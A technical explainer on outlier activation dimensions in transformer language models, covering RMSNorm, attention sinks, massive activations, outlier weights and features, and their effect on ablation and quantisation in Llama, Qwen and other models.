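# Outlier activation dimensions as single points of failure in language models

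## Hidden states, normalisation and attention in a transformer

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and most current ones use a design called the transformer. A transformer holds several thousand numbers for every word or word fragment it has read. Outlier activation dimensions are the few positions among those thousands where the numbers grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Some models depend heavily on them. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four such numbers to zero in Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta with about seven billion learned parameters. The model could no longer predict text, although they had left millions of other numbers alone.

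Most of a transformer consists of large matrix multiplications, each of which mixes thousands of numbers at once, so it is not obvious why a network should depend on four numbers. Understanding this result requires knowing how those numbers arise, how the network rescales them, and what researchers mean when they say that a model has failed.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (Meta, *Llama 2*, 2023). For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers in a learned table, the embedding. In Llama-2-7B, the list has 4,096 entries and keeps that length through all 32 layers (Cancedda, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, 2024). A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state. Each of the 4,096 positions in the list is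 a dimension, and the number at one dimension for one token is an activation. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about four million activations after every layer.

A layer contains two blocks, an attention block and then a feed-forward block. Each of them reads the hidden state, computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to what was there. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, slightly simplified, block $i$ does this:

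$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state that enters the block, $F_i$ is the block's own computation, and RMSNorm is a rescaling step. (In an attention block, $F_i$ also takes in the hidden states of earlier tokens.) Applying the formula repeatedly gives a plain sum:

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j))$$

The hidden state is a running total of the embedding and everything the blocks have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the blocks exchange information by writing to it and reading from it. Because blocks add to the total rather than replace it, outliers can persist. If an early block adds 2,000 to one dimension, the 2,000 is still there thirty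 layers later unless another block adds roughly −2,000.

### RMSNorm

A block does not read the residual stream directly. It reads a rescaled copy, and Llama models do the rescaling with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for an older method, LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector before it rescales. Zhang and Sennrich dropped the subtraction, got comparable results on several tasks and cut running time by 7% to 64%. For a hidden state with $d$ dimensions the formula is

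$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_k = g_k\,\frac{h_k}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} h_m^2}$$

Each dimension $k$ has its own learned gain, $g_k$. Every entry is divided by the root mean square of the whole vector, so one entry can affect all the others.

In a hidden state of only four numbers, (1, −2, 2, 4), the squares add up to 25, their mean is 6.25, and the root of that mean is 2.5. With the gains set to 1, normalisation divides each entry by 2.5 and gives (0.4, −0.8, 0.8, 1.6). If the last entry changes from 4 to 400, the root mean square rises to about 200 and the result becomes (0.005, −0.01, 0.01, 2.0). The first three normalised entries shrink by a factor of 80, although their values before normalisation have not changed. The last entry is a hundred times larger before normalisation, but its normalised value rises only from 1.6 to 2.0.

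After normalisation, but before the gains are applied, no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 2 for four dimensions and 64 for 4,096. In one measurement on Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found a largest activation of 2,622 and a median magnitude of 0.2. Normalisation shrinks an entry of 0.2 to below 0.005 if the same hidden state contains an entry of 2,622, so for practical purposes the next block's input consists almost entirely of the outlier.

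The position of the normalisation step also matters. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the original transformer for translation. That model added each block's output to the residual stream, and then normalisation rescaled the stream. Llama models use the reverse order, known as pre-normalisation. They rescale only the copy that each block reads, so the residual stream keeps its original numbers and can hold a value in the thousands despite the many normalisation steps.

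### Attention and softmax

The attention block moves information from one token to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. From each token's normalised hidden state, a head computes three shorter vectors by matrix multiplication: a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the square root of their length, a correction that Vaswani and colleagues added because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

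$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The sum in the denominator stops at token $i$ because token $i$ cannot attend to later tokens.

Since the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, the weights always add up to one. If a head gives three tokens a score of 0 each, each token gets a weight of one third. The weights stay the same if all three scores fall to −10, because only the differences between scores matter. A head therefore cannot attend to nothing by lowering all its scores. It can, however, concentrate its weight on one token by raising that token's score above the others. With scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first token gets almost 99% of the weight.

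Cancedda uses this fixed total to explain attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention whatever they mean. Often a head has nothing useful to contribute in a given context, and the weight has to go somewhere. Training can settle on a token whose value vector barely disturbs the prediction, usually the first one. (The first token is a special case in another way too. It has no predecessors, so its weight on itself is always one.)

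### The gated feed-forward block

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the 2017 design it multiplied the hidden state by one matrix, replaced negative results with zero and multiplied by a second matrix. Llama models use a gated version with three matrices, SwiGLU, which comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

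The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. In Llama-2-7B, the first two matrices each expand the 4,096 numbers to 11,008, and $W_{\text{down}}$ brings the result back to 4,096. SiLU$(z)$ is close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, so the first branch acts as a gate on the second.

When the gate is wide open, the block in effect multiplies two numbers that both depend on the same input. If both double, their product quadruples, whereas the output of the 2017 design would only double. This makes the gated block a good amplifier, but Shazeer adopted it because it predicted missing text slightly better than the older block with the same parameter count and computation. He credited the improvement to "divine benevolence" and had no theory to explain it.

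### Perplexity and ablation

After the last layer, one more RMSNorm and one more matrix turn the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Perplexity summarises how good those probabilities are on a real text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. The intact Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five or six tokens. Perplexity has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs. It also depends on the text and the tokeniser, so it is most useful for comparing one model before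 and after a change.

The change is often an ablation, in which a researcher removes or overwrites a component to see what depends on it. Zero is the obvious replacement value, but it is very unusual for a dimension that is normally at 2,500. Researchers can instead use the component's average over many texts, which removes its information about the particular text but keeps its usual size. The two methods can give completely different results. Replacing the four numbers in Llama-2-7B with their averages did practically no harm.

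The size of an ablation does not predict the damage. Cancedda removed a quarter of the directions in the hidden state of Llama-2-13B after layer 12, but spared a small set that attention sinks depend on. The model still worked, although its average negative log-probability rose from 2.47 to 2.74, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from roughly 11.8 to 15.5.

### Storing a number in eight bits

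Quantisation is a routine source of milder damage than deliberate ablation. It rounds weights or activations to low-precision numbers, such as 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. A common scheme finds the largest magnitude $M$ in a group of numbers and sets a scale $s = M/127$. It stores each number $x$ as the integer nearest to $x/s$, which lies between −127 and 127, and multiplies that integer by $s$ to recover an approximation of $x$. The rounding error is at most $s/2$.

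If the largest number in the group is 1.1, the scale is about 0.0087. A value of 0.2 becomes the integer 23 and comes back as 0.199. If the same group also contains the 2,622 from Llama-2-7B, the scale rises to about 20.6, and everything below about 10.3 becomes 0, including the 0.2. The hundredth-largest activation measured by Sun, Chen and colleagues was 10.6, so a single scale would round nearly all the smaller ones to 0.

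### Why single coordinates matter

It is still odd for an outlier to sit at one dimension, because matrix multiplication has no preferred coordinates. One could rotate the residual stream, which changes its coordinates but preserves all lengths, and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. The model would then compute the same function. RMSNorm doesn't prevent this once its gains have been multiplied into the next matrix, since a rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues therefore argued in 2021 that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". On that view, a large signal should be spread across many dimensions. A random rotation, for example, would turn a single value of 2,622 into 4,096 values with a typical size of about 41.

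Trained models do not look like that, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of those dimensions produced values above 6, their threshold for an outlier. They first suspected LayerNorm, which treats coordinates individually, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector. They then rotated the trained model as described above, and its prediction error barely changed, which counts against the idea that rounding in the hardware makes some coordinates special. They also trained new models with random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the blocks, and these learned just as well.

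The remaining candidate was the training algorithm. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps separate running statistics for every weight and uses them to scale that weight's updates, so the updates depend on the coordinate system in which the weights are written. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not consider this explanation proved. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then tested it by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method that has no preferred coordinates. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows with extreme values. It passed 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under stochastic gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to predict equally well. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, though it comes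 from a very small model.

Coordinates seem to have some significance even apart from the outliers. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched individual dimensions between independently trained models by how they responded to 627 sentences. The researchers excluded the first token and final punctuation because the hidden states there were much larger than the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

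Once training has put a huge value in one dimension, particular stored numbers handle that dimension: one gain in each RMSNorm, one row or column in each matrix, and perhaps one quantisation scale. An error in any of these affects the whole value. A rotated copy of the model would compute the same thing but spread the value across many dimensions, so a similar error would affect only a small share of it.

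## Four things called outliers

In research on language models, "outlier" can mean a stored weight, a dimension or a single activation. Attention sinks, which are tokens, come up in many of the same papers because they usually occur alongside massive activations. These are easy to confuse, and a test for one can miss another. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the two dimensions that carry massive activations are not among the ten that qualify as outlier features.

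### Outlier weights in BERT

BERT is a model that Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. Each of its layers ends with LayerNorm, which has a learned gain and bias for every dimension, so an unusual value of either directly affects the hidden state. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that a few of these parameters lay far from the rest, at the same dimensions in layer after layer. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its gain and its bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers.

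Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, 308 and 381, met this test. Across the 12 layers, they account for 48 outlier weights in a model with about 110 million parameters. Zeroing those weights seriously damaged the model. The researchers examined six BERT-type models and had to loosen the test for two of them. For BERT-large, a dimension had to pass in only a third of the layers, and for RoBERTa the threshold was lowered to two standard deviations. With those changes, every model had two or three outlier dimensions. Their positions are an accident of training, since the copies of BERT-base that Google and Hugging Face distribute have outliers in different places.

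With these weights, up to 95% of tokens in Wikipedia articles had abnormally large values at the outlier dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues found similar outliers in BART, XLNet, ELECTRA and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next token. GPT-2's layers end with a feed-forward matrix rather than LayerNorm, and its outlier weights are in that matrix.

### Outlier features

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) investigated why 8-bit arithmetic worked in small language models but failed in large ones, and traced the failure to a few dimensions with large values. They defined an outlier feature as a dimension whose magnitude reaches 6.0 or more in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens.

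The thresholds are practical choices. The researchers picked 6.0 because 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once values of 6.0 or more were kept in 16 bits. They set the other two limits so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier feature. The next candidate in that model appeared in only one layer, so the layer limit at least falls in a real gap between the two features.

They applied the test to ten models, seven of which appear below. The Meta models belong to one series, and GPT-J comes from the research group EleutherAI.

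| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Meta | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Meta | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Meta | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Meta | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

Dettmers and colleagues describe a "phase shift" between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where outlier features spread to every layer and to three quarters of tokens. The evidence for such a narrow range is thin, because the models at either end of it come from different organisations. Within Meta's series, the change could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

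Their second interpretation is that outlier features spread smoothly as perplexity falls. The number of outlier features fits this well. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 has two, while Meta's slightly smaller model, which predicts text better, has four. Coverage fits less well, because the outlier features of Meta's 2.7-billion-parameter model reach fewer layers and far fewer tokens than those of its 1.3-billion-parameter model. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the number of outlier features seems to depend on how well a model predicts text and not just on its size.

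By 6.7 billion parameters, the pattern is very regular. A 2,048-token text produces about 150,000 outlier values across the whole model, all in the same six dimensions. The most common of those dimensions has a median value of −40, whereas ordinary dimensions stay roughly between −3.5 and 3.5. Most outlier dimensions keep one sign throughout.

### Attention sinks

Researchers reported signs of attention sinks before they reported either kind of outlier. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT's attention tends to fall on the marker that separates two sentences. Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023, when they found them at the first few tokens of a text in Llama-type models.

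A survey, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, gives a formal test. In a text of $L$ tokens with attention weights $a_{ij}$, token $j$ is a sink if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ij} > \tau\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ik}$$

The left side is the total attention that token $j$ receives, $\mu$ is the average of that total over all tokens, and $\tau$ is a threshold, for which the survey gives 1,000 as an example. Each token's weights add up to one, so $\mu$ is always exactly 1. With the example threshold, a token's total must therefore exceed 1,000. No token can reach that in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, and at most four can in a text of 4,096, so a threshold of this kind only makes sense with a stated text length.

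Su and colleagues also require that the token carry little information, though they set no numerical threshold for this. A name that many later words refer back to may therefore attract a lot of attention without being a sink. In practice, the sink is usually the first token. The survey reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention of any token in 98% of heads.

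### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced the term "massive activations" in 2024. An activation qualifies if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude after the same layer. Others had already seen such values. In 2021, for example, Timkey and van Schijndel reported activations of up to 3,000 near the end of GPT-2, but described them as properties of a dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues noticed that the token matters as much as the dimension. An outlier feature is a column of numbers, one for each token, many of them large, whereas a massive activation is a single number, and the same dimension may have an ordinary value at the next token.

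After this discovery, researchers returned to the weights to find the ones that produce massive activations. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) defines "massive weights" as the rows of the gate and up matrices that produce the largest intermediate values in one early feed-forward block when the model reads its start-of-text marker. In Llama-3-8B, the top five rows of each matrix contain 40,960 parameters in total, or 0.0005% of the model. The same year, Yu and colleagues described super weights, single parameters whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude.

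"Outlier weight" thus has three definitions, which may pick out different parameters. Kovaleva and colleagues define it by the parameter's own value, and Oh and colleagues by the activation it produces. A super weight is defined by how much removing it harms the model, so it need not be large.

### Llama-2-7B under all four definitions

In Llama-2-7B, a standard test text, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", produces four massive activations among more than 30,000 values. They occur at two tokens, "Summer" and the first full stop, in dimensions 1415 and 2533. In one measurement, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations appear after layer 2 and hardly change until layer 30 of 32. A newline can replace the full stop, and a text with neither has only two massive activations, both on the first token. The values vary little from text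 to text. Across 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest, which is negative, averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83.

Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for outlier features in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B using 100 passages of 4,096 tokens each. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature only if it met the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues in more than 90 of the passages. They found ten outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model. None of these dimensions had massive activations.

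Dimensions 1415 and 2533 do not count as outlier features because their massive activations occur on too few tokens. A value of 2,622 is well above the 6.0 threshold, and these dimensions easily pass the layer test, with large values in about 29 of 32 layers. But the token test requires large values on 6% of tokens, or 246 in a text of 4,096, and massive activations occur on only two. The lack of overlap therefore means that these dimensions usually stay below 6 on ordinary tokens. In a passage of 33 tokens or fewer, two tokens are more than 6%, so the same dimensions would count as outlier features.

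The counts of ten and 25 are not directly comparable with the six and seven that Dettmers and colleagues found in models of similar size. Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the attention matrices and the first feed-forward matrix, most of which have already been normalised, while Sun, Chen and colleagues studied the residual stream.

Llama-2-7B also has outlier weights, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in the feed-forward matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ of layer 2. These abnormally large entries are in the rows that write to the dimensions with massive activations. They act on every token but produce an enormous output only for spike tokens. From layer 3 onwards, "Summer" and the first full stop receive most of the attention, which makes them the attention sinks.

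In this model, then, sinks and massive activations occur at the same tokens, massive activations and outlier weights occur in the same dimensions, and outlier features are separate from both. Llama-2-13B similarly has an outlier normalisation gain in a dimension that also has a massive activation. Sinks do not depend on massive activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model of the same size with normalisation arranged differently. Its largest activation was 92 instead of 3,818, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46% to 42%.

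### Layers, tokens and dimensions across model families

Most models follow the Llama-2-7B pattern, in which massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer and disappear near the end. The measurements in the table are from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, except for the starting layer in Llama-3-8B, which Oh and colleagues located. The last column gives the share of the vocabulary that produces massive activations when placed first in a text.

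| Model | Layers | Appear in layer | Cancelled in layer | Vocabulary affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 99.65% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 | 99.65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 2 | 32 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 99.93% |

In these models, almost any token becomes a spike token if it comes first. The few exceptions are mainly rare characters from scripts that barely appeared in the training data.

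Models differ in which tokens after the first have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only on the first token in Llama-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. In Llama-2-7B, they also appear on the first full stop or newline. In Llama-2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, among others, they also appear on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In Llama-2-70B, the token "2" can have one too, but only in certain contexts such as dates.

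Mistral-7B is a disputed case. Sun, Chen and colleagues put it in that larger group, with massive activations on the first token and on some other tokens. Oh and colleagues found them on the first full stop and not on the first token. When they put the start-of-text marker in front, the massive activations moved from the full stop to the marker. Papers differ on whether the input begins with this marker, and that choice can change the result.

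The marker matters even more in Google's Gemma models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, tested 18 models with and without it. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with the marker. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, had none either way, although an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo did. So massive activations are very common in this sample, but a language model can work without them. The study also found some on content words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models.

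The outlier dimensions vary the least. Each model has only a few, often two, and they stay the same from text to text. Training a model to chat usually doesn't change the outliers' positions or sizes. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B share an outlier dimension, which led Sun, Chen and colleagues to suggest that Mistral AI built the second model from the first.

The largest activations reach about 400 in Llama-3.2-1B, 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, more than 15,000 in Llama-2-70B and more than 65,536 in Gemma-3. These are all open-weight models, so the figures don't cover the leading closed models.

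Some newer designs replace most attention layers with linear attention, which needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the affected tokens in the usual test sentence are again mainly the first token and the first full stop, but the massive activations appear in different layers. With one full-attention layer for every 24 linear ones, they are isolated spikes just before each full-attention layer. With more frequent full-attention layers, the spikes join up and approach the familiar plateau.

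### Cases near the thresholds

The definition of a massive activation applies to one layer at a time, regardless of how the value got there. In Phi-2 and OPT, large values build up over many layers. Falcon-2-11B reaches them in several steps, and in some Gemma models they keep rising through the network. An activation that grows from 60 to 90 to 120 could therefore first count as massive at the third layer, even though it grew by the same amount at the layer before. For such models, the layer where massive activations appear depends partly on the choice of 100 as the limit.

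The ratio to the median is also hard to apply. Sun, Chen and colleagues ask for "at least or around" 1,000 times the median, while Owen and colleagues require a full 1,000. The fifth-largest activation in the Llama-2-7B measurement was 156.9, which is above 100 and 785 times the published median of 0.2. But that median is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 630 to 1,050. Sun, Chen and colleagues count only four massive activations.

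In Llama-2-13B the choice of threshold makes no difference, because the magnitudes drop from 781 to 51. Mixtral-8x7B has no such gap. Its five largest values are 7,100, 5,296, 1,014.5, 467.8 and 302.8, its tenth is 182.8, and the median is 0.3. The fifth is almost exactly at the threshold, so the number of massive activations is fairly arbitrary.

Changes in the median can also produce odd classifications. Owen and colleagues trained several versions of a Llama-type model with one billion parameters to see which design changes prevent massive activations. One version had a maximum of 235 and a median of 0.2, a ratio of 1,175, so it still had massive activations. Another had a maximum of 158 and a median of 0.7, a ratio of about 226, so it did not. A third had a maximum of 1,512, slightly more than the unmodified model, but its median had risen to 3.1. Its ratio of 488 is too low for the strict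 definition, yet they list it as still having massive activations. Their judgement seems sensible, and it suggests that reporting the maximum and the median separately is more useful than giving a single yes or no.

Some important values meet none of the definitions. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues traced the massive activations of Llama-3.2-1B back to the input of the feed-forward block that produces them. In the example they show, one entry of the first token's normalised input was about 8.8, and all the others were below 2 in magnitude. The massive activations depend on that entry, but it is too small to be one itself. A high value at one token in one layer also does not qualify as an outlier feature, so a search that relied only on the published thresholds would miss it.

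| | What it is | How many tokens it touches | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier weight | A stored parameter that is extreme in size or in effect | It acts on all tokens; the values it produces are large for up to 95% of them in BERT, but only for spike tokens in newer models | LayerNorm gains and biases at fixed dimensions in BERT; often the feed-forward block of one early layer in newer models |
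| Outlier feature | A dimension with magnitudes of 6.0 or more in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens | From 6% to about 75% in the models of Dettmers and colleagues | One fixed dimension, across many layers |
| Attention sink | A token that receives far more attention than average and carries little information | Usually one or a few | The first token or a delimiter, in many heads |
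| Massive activation | A single activation above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | Usually one or a few | A fixed dimension of a spike token, usually from an early layer until close to the last |

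## How a layer produces a massive activation

In Llama-2-7B, the hidden state of the token "Summer" has values of ordinary size when it enters the second layer, but one value exceeds 2,000 when it leaves. Only a small part of the network is involved. Attention turns the hidden state towards a particular direction, one feed-forward block greatly amplifies the component along that direction, and the residual stream carries the result to layer 31, where another block subtracts it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this sequence in seven Llama and Qwen models. Other groups have tested parts of it and disagree about some details.

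### What attention does to the first token

Normalisation, the feed-forward block and the residual sum treat every position alike. If the first token is special whatever word it is, the cause should therefore lie in attention, the only step that mixes positions. The first token has no predecessors, so every head gives it a weight of one on itself and its query and key make no difference. All that remains of the attention block is a matrix multiplication:

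$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h) = \Big(\sum_{m} W_O^{(m)} W_V^{(m)}\Big)\,\tilde h$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state, $W_V^{(m)}$ computes the value vector in head $m$, and $W_O^{(m)}$ maps the head's output back to a full-length vector. The matrix in brackets is the same in every prompt. A later token instead receives a mixture of value vectors that depends on the text before it.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a simple model of the difference. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and share a common component of length $\alpha$, while the rest of each vector points in a random direction. If a token attends to earlier tokens with weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

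$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

For the first token, the sum is 1, so the output keeps its full length. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions, the sum is 0.1. With $\alpha^2 = 0.3$, the length then falls to about 0.61 because the random parts partly cancel. Measured lengths in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B follow this pattern, averaging 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second and 0.59 for the sixty-fifth.

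However, the next blocks probably don't respond to length alone. In Llama-3.2-1B the averages for the first and second tokens are 1.04 and 1.03, a very small gap for a mechanism that almost always distinguishes the two. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary token in the middle of a text in Llama-2-7B and pushed its attention output further away from the average output, and the token became an attention sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor, which lengthens it without changing its direction, had no such effect.

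Their other experiment is the best evidence that a token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself. They changed the attention mask so that the eleventh token could not attend to earlier tokens, and did not change the mask for later tokens. The eleventh token became a sink, so a token does not have to come first to become one if its attention output, like the first token's, includes nothing from other tokens.

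Attention marks the first token in a way that is easy to detect. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that after the first attention block of Llama-2, a linear boundary separates the hidden states of first tokens from all others, and a single unit in the following feed-forward block can make this separation. They also identified units in the next layer that respond to the mark. Setting these units' outputs to zero greatly reduced the size of the first token's hidden state.

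### The quadratic amplifier

In the gated feed-forward block, each intermediate unit $i$ has one row $g_i$ in the gate matrix and one row $u_i$ in the up matrix. It multiplies $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot \tilde h)$ by $u_i \cdot \tilde h$, and $W_{\text{down}}$ adds up the products. Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through Llama-2-7B and found that SiLU hardly changes the gate values of spike tokens in the blocks that create and cancel massive activations. One can therefore replace SiLU$(z)$ with $z$, and output dimension $k$ becomes

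$$y_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^{\top} S_k\,\tilde h$$

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries, and the symmetric matrix $S_k$ holds the weights. Any such matrix splits into perpendicular directions $s_{k,m}$, its eigenvectors, each with a strength $\lambda_{k,m}$, its eigenvalue:

$$\tilde h^{\top} S_k\,\tilde h = \sum_m \lambda_{k,m}\,(s_{k,m}\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

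For an ordinary output dimension no single term stands out. For the dimensions that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term is enough:

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

The angle $\theta$ lies between the input and the trigger direction $s$. The factor $d$ appears because normalisation gives every input the length $\sqrt d$ once the gains are part of the next matrix. (The paper's last step prints $\sqrt d$ and an unsquared cosine, which seems to be a slip.) With 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented input has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of 1/4,096 and produces an output of about $\lambda_k$. An input at 60 degrees to the trigger direction produces 1,024 times as much, and a perfectly aligned one 4,096 times. The same block can therefore produce activations in the thousands for a few tokens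 while barely changing most others.

The trigger direction is nearly the same for all the affected dimensions, which is why I have written $s$ without an index.

As a result, a token that aligns with it activates all of these dimensions together, and the ratio between any two of their values is $\lambda_k/\lambda_{k'}$, which is constant for a given model. The sign of each value is also constant, because a square is never negative. Published values for Llama-2-7B fit this well. If the two larger massive activations in the test text (2,622 and 1,547) belong to one spike token and the two smaller ones (802 and 477) to the other, the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68.

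The weights show the same structure. Very large matrices $S_k$ occur only in the blocks that create or cancel massive activations, and only for the affected dimensions. The abnormally large entries of $W_{\text{down}}$ belong to units whose gate and up rows are almost parallel. If $u_i$ is a multiple of $g_i$, the unit squares its input. Oh and colleagues found the first extreme values of Llama-3-8B in the intermediate vector, before $W_{\text{down}}$. Mixtral-8x7B has eight parallel feed-forward blocks in every layer and sends each token to two of them, but in the layer where the massive activations arise, it assigns the start-of-text marker almost entirely to one.

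### Full stops and newlines

A full stop in mid-sentence can attend to earlier tokens, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that many heads in the early layers give most of its attention to the full stop itself. This happens because the normalised states of delimiters are unusually long. Normalisation gives every vector the same length and then multiplies each dimension by its gain, so a vector whose large entries fall on dimensions with large gains comes out longer. The embeddings of delimiters are nearly parallel to the vector of gains. Because the full stop attends mostly to itself in these heads, its attention output is close to what it would be at the start of a text, and the same matrix turns that output towards the same trigger direction.

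The masking experiment of Li and colleagues makes this plausible because it shows that a token in any position can become a sink if it attends only to itself. It is less clear why only the first full stop has massive activations in Llama-2-7B, since a second full stop has the same embedding and should attend to itself for the same reason.

### One input dimension

Mao and colleagues tested the assumption that SiLU changes the gate values little. They compared the values before and after SiLU for the first token of random texts, in the block that produces the massive activations. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. The table also gives the sign of the input that triggers the spike and the number of columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ that account for its shape.

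| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Trigger sign | Main columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | + | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | + | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | + | 1 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | − | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | − | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | − | 3 |

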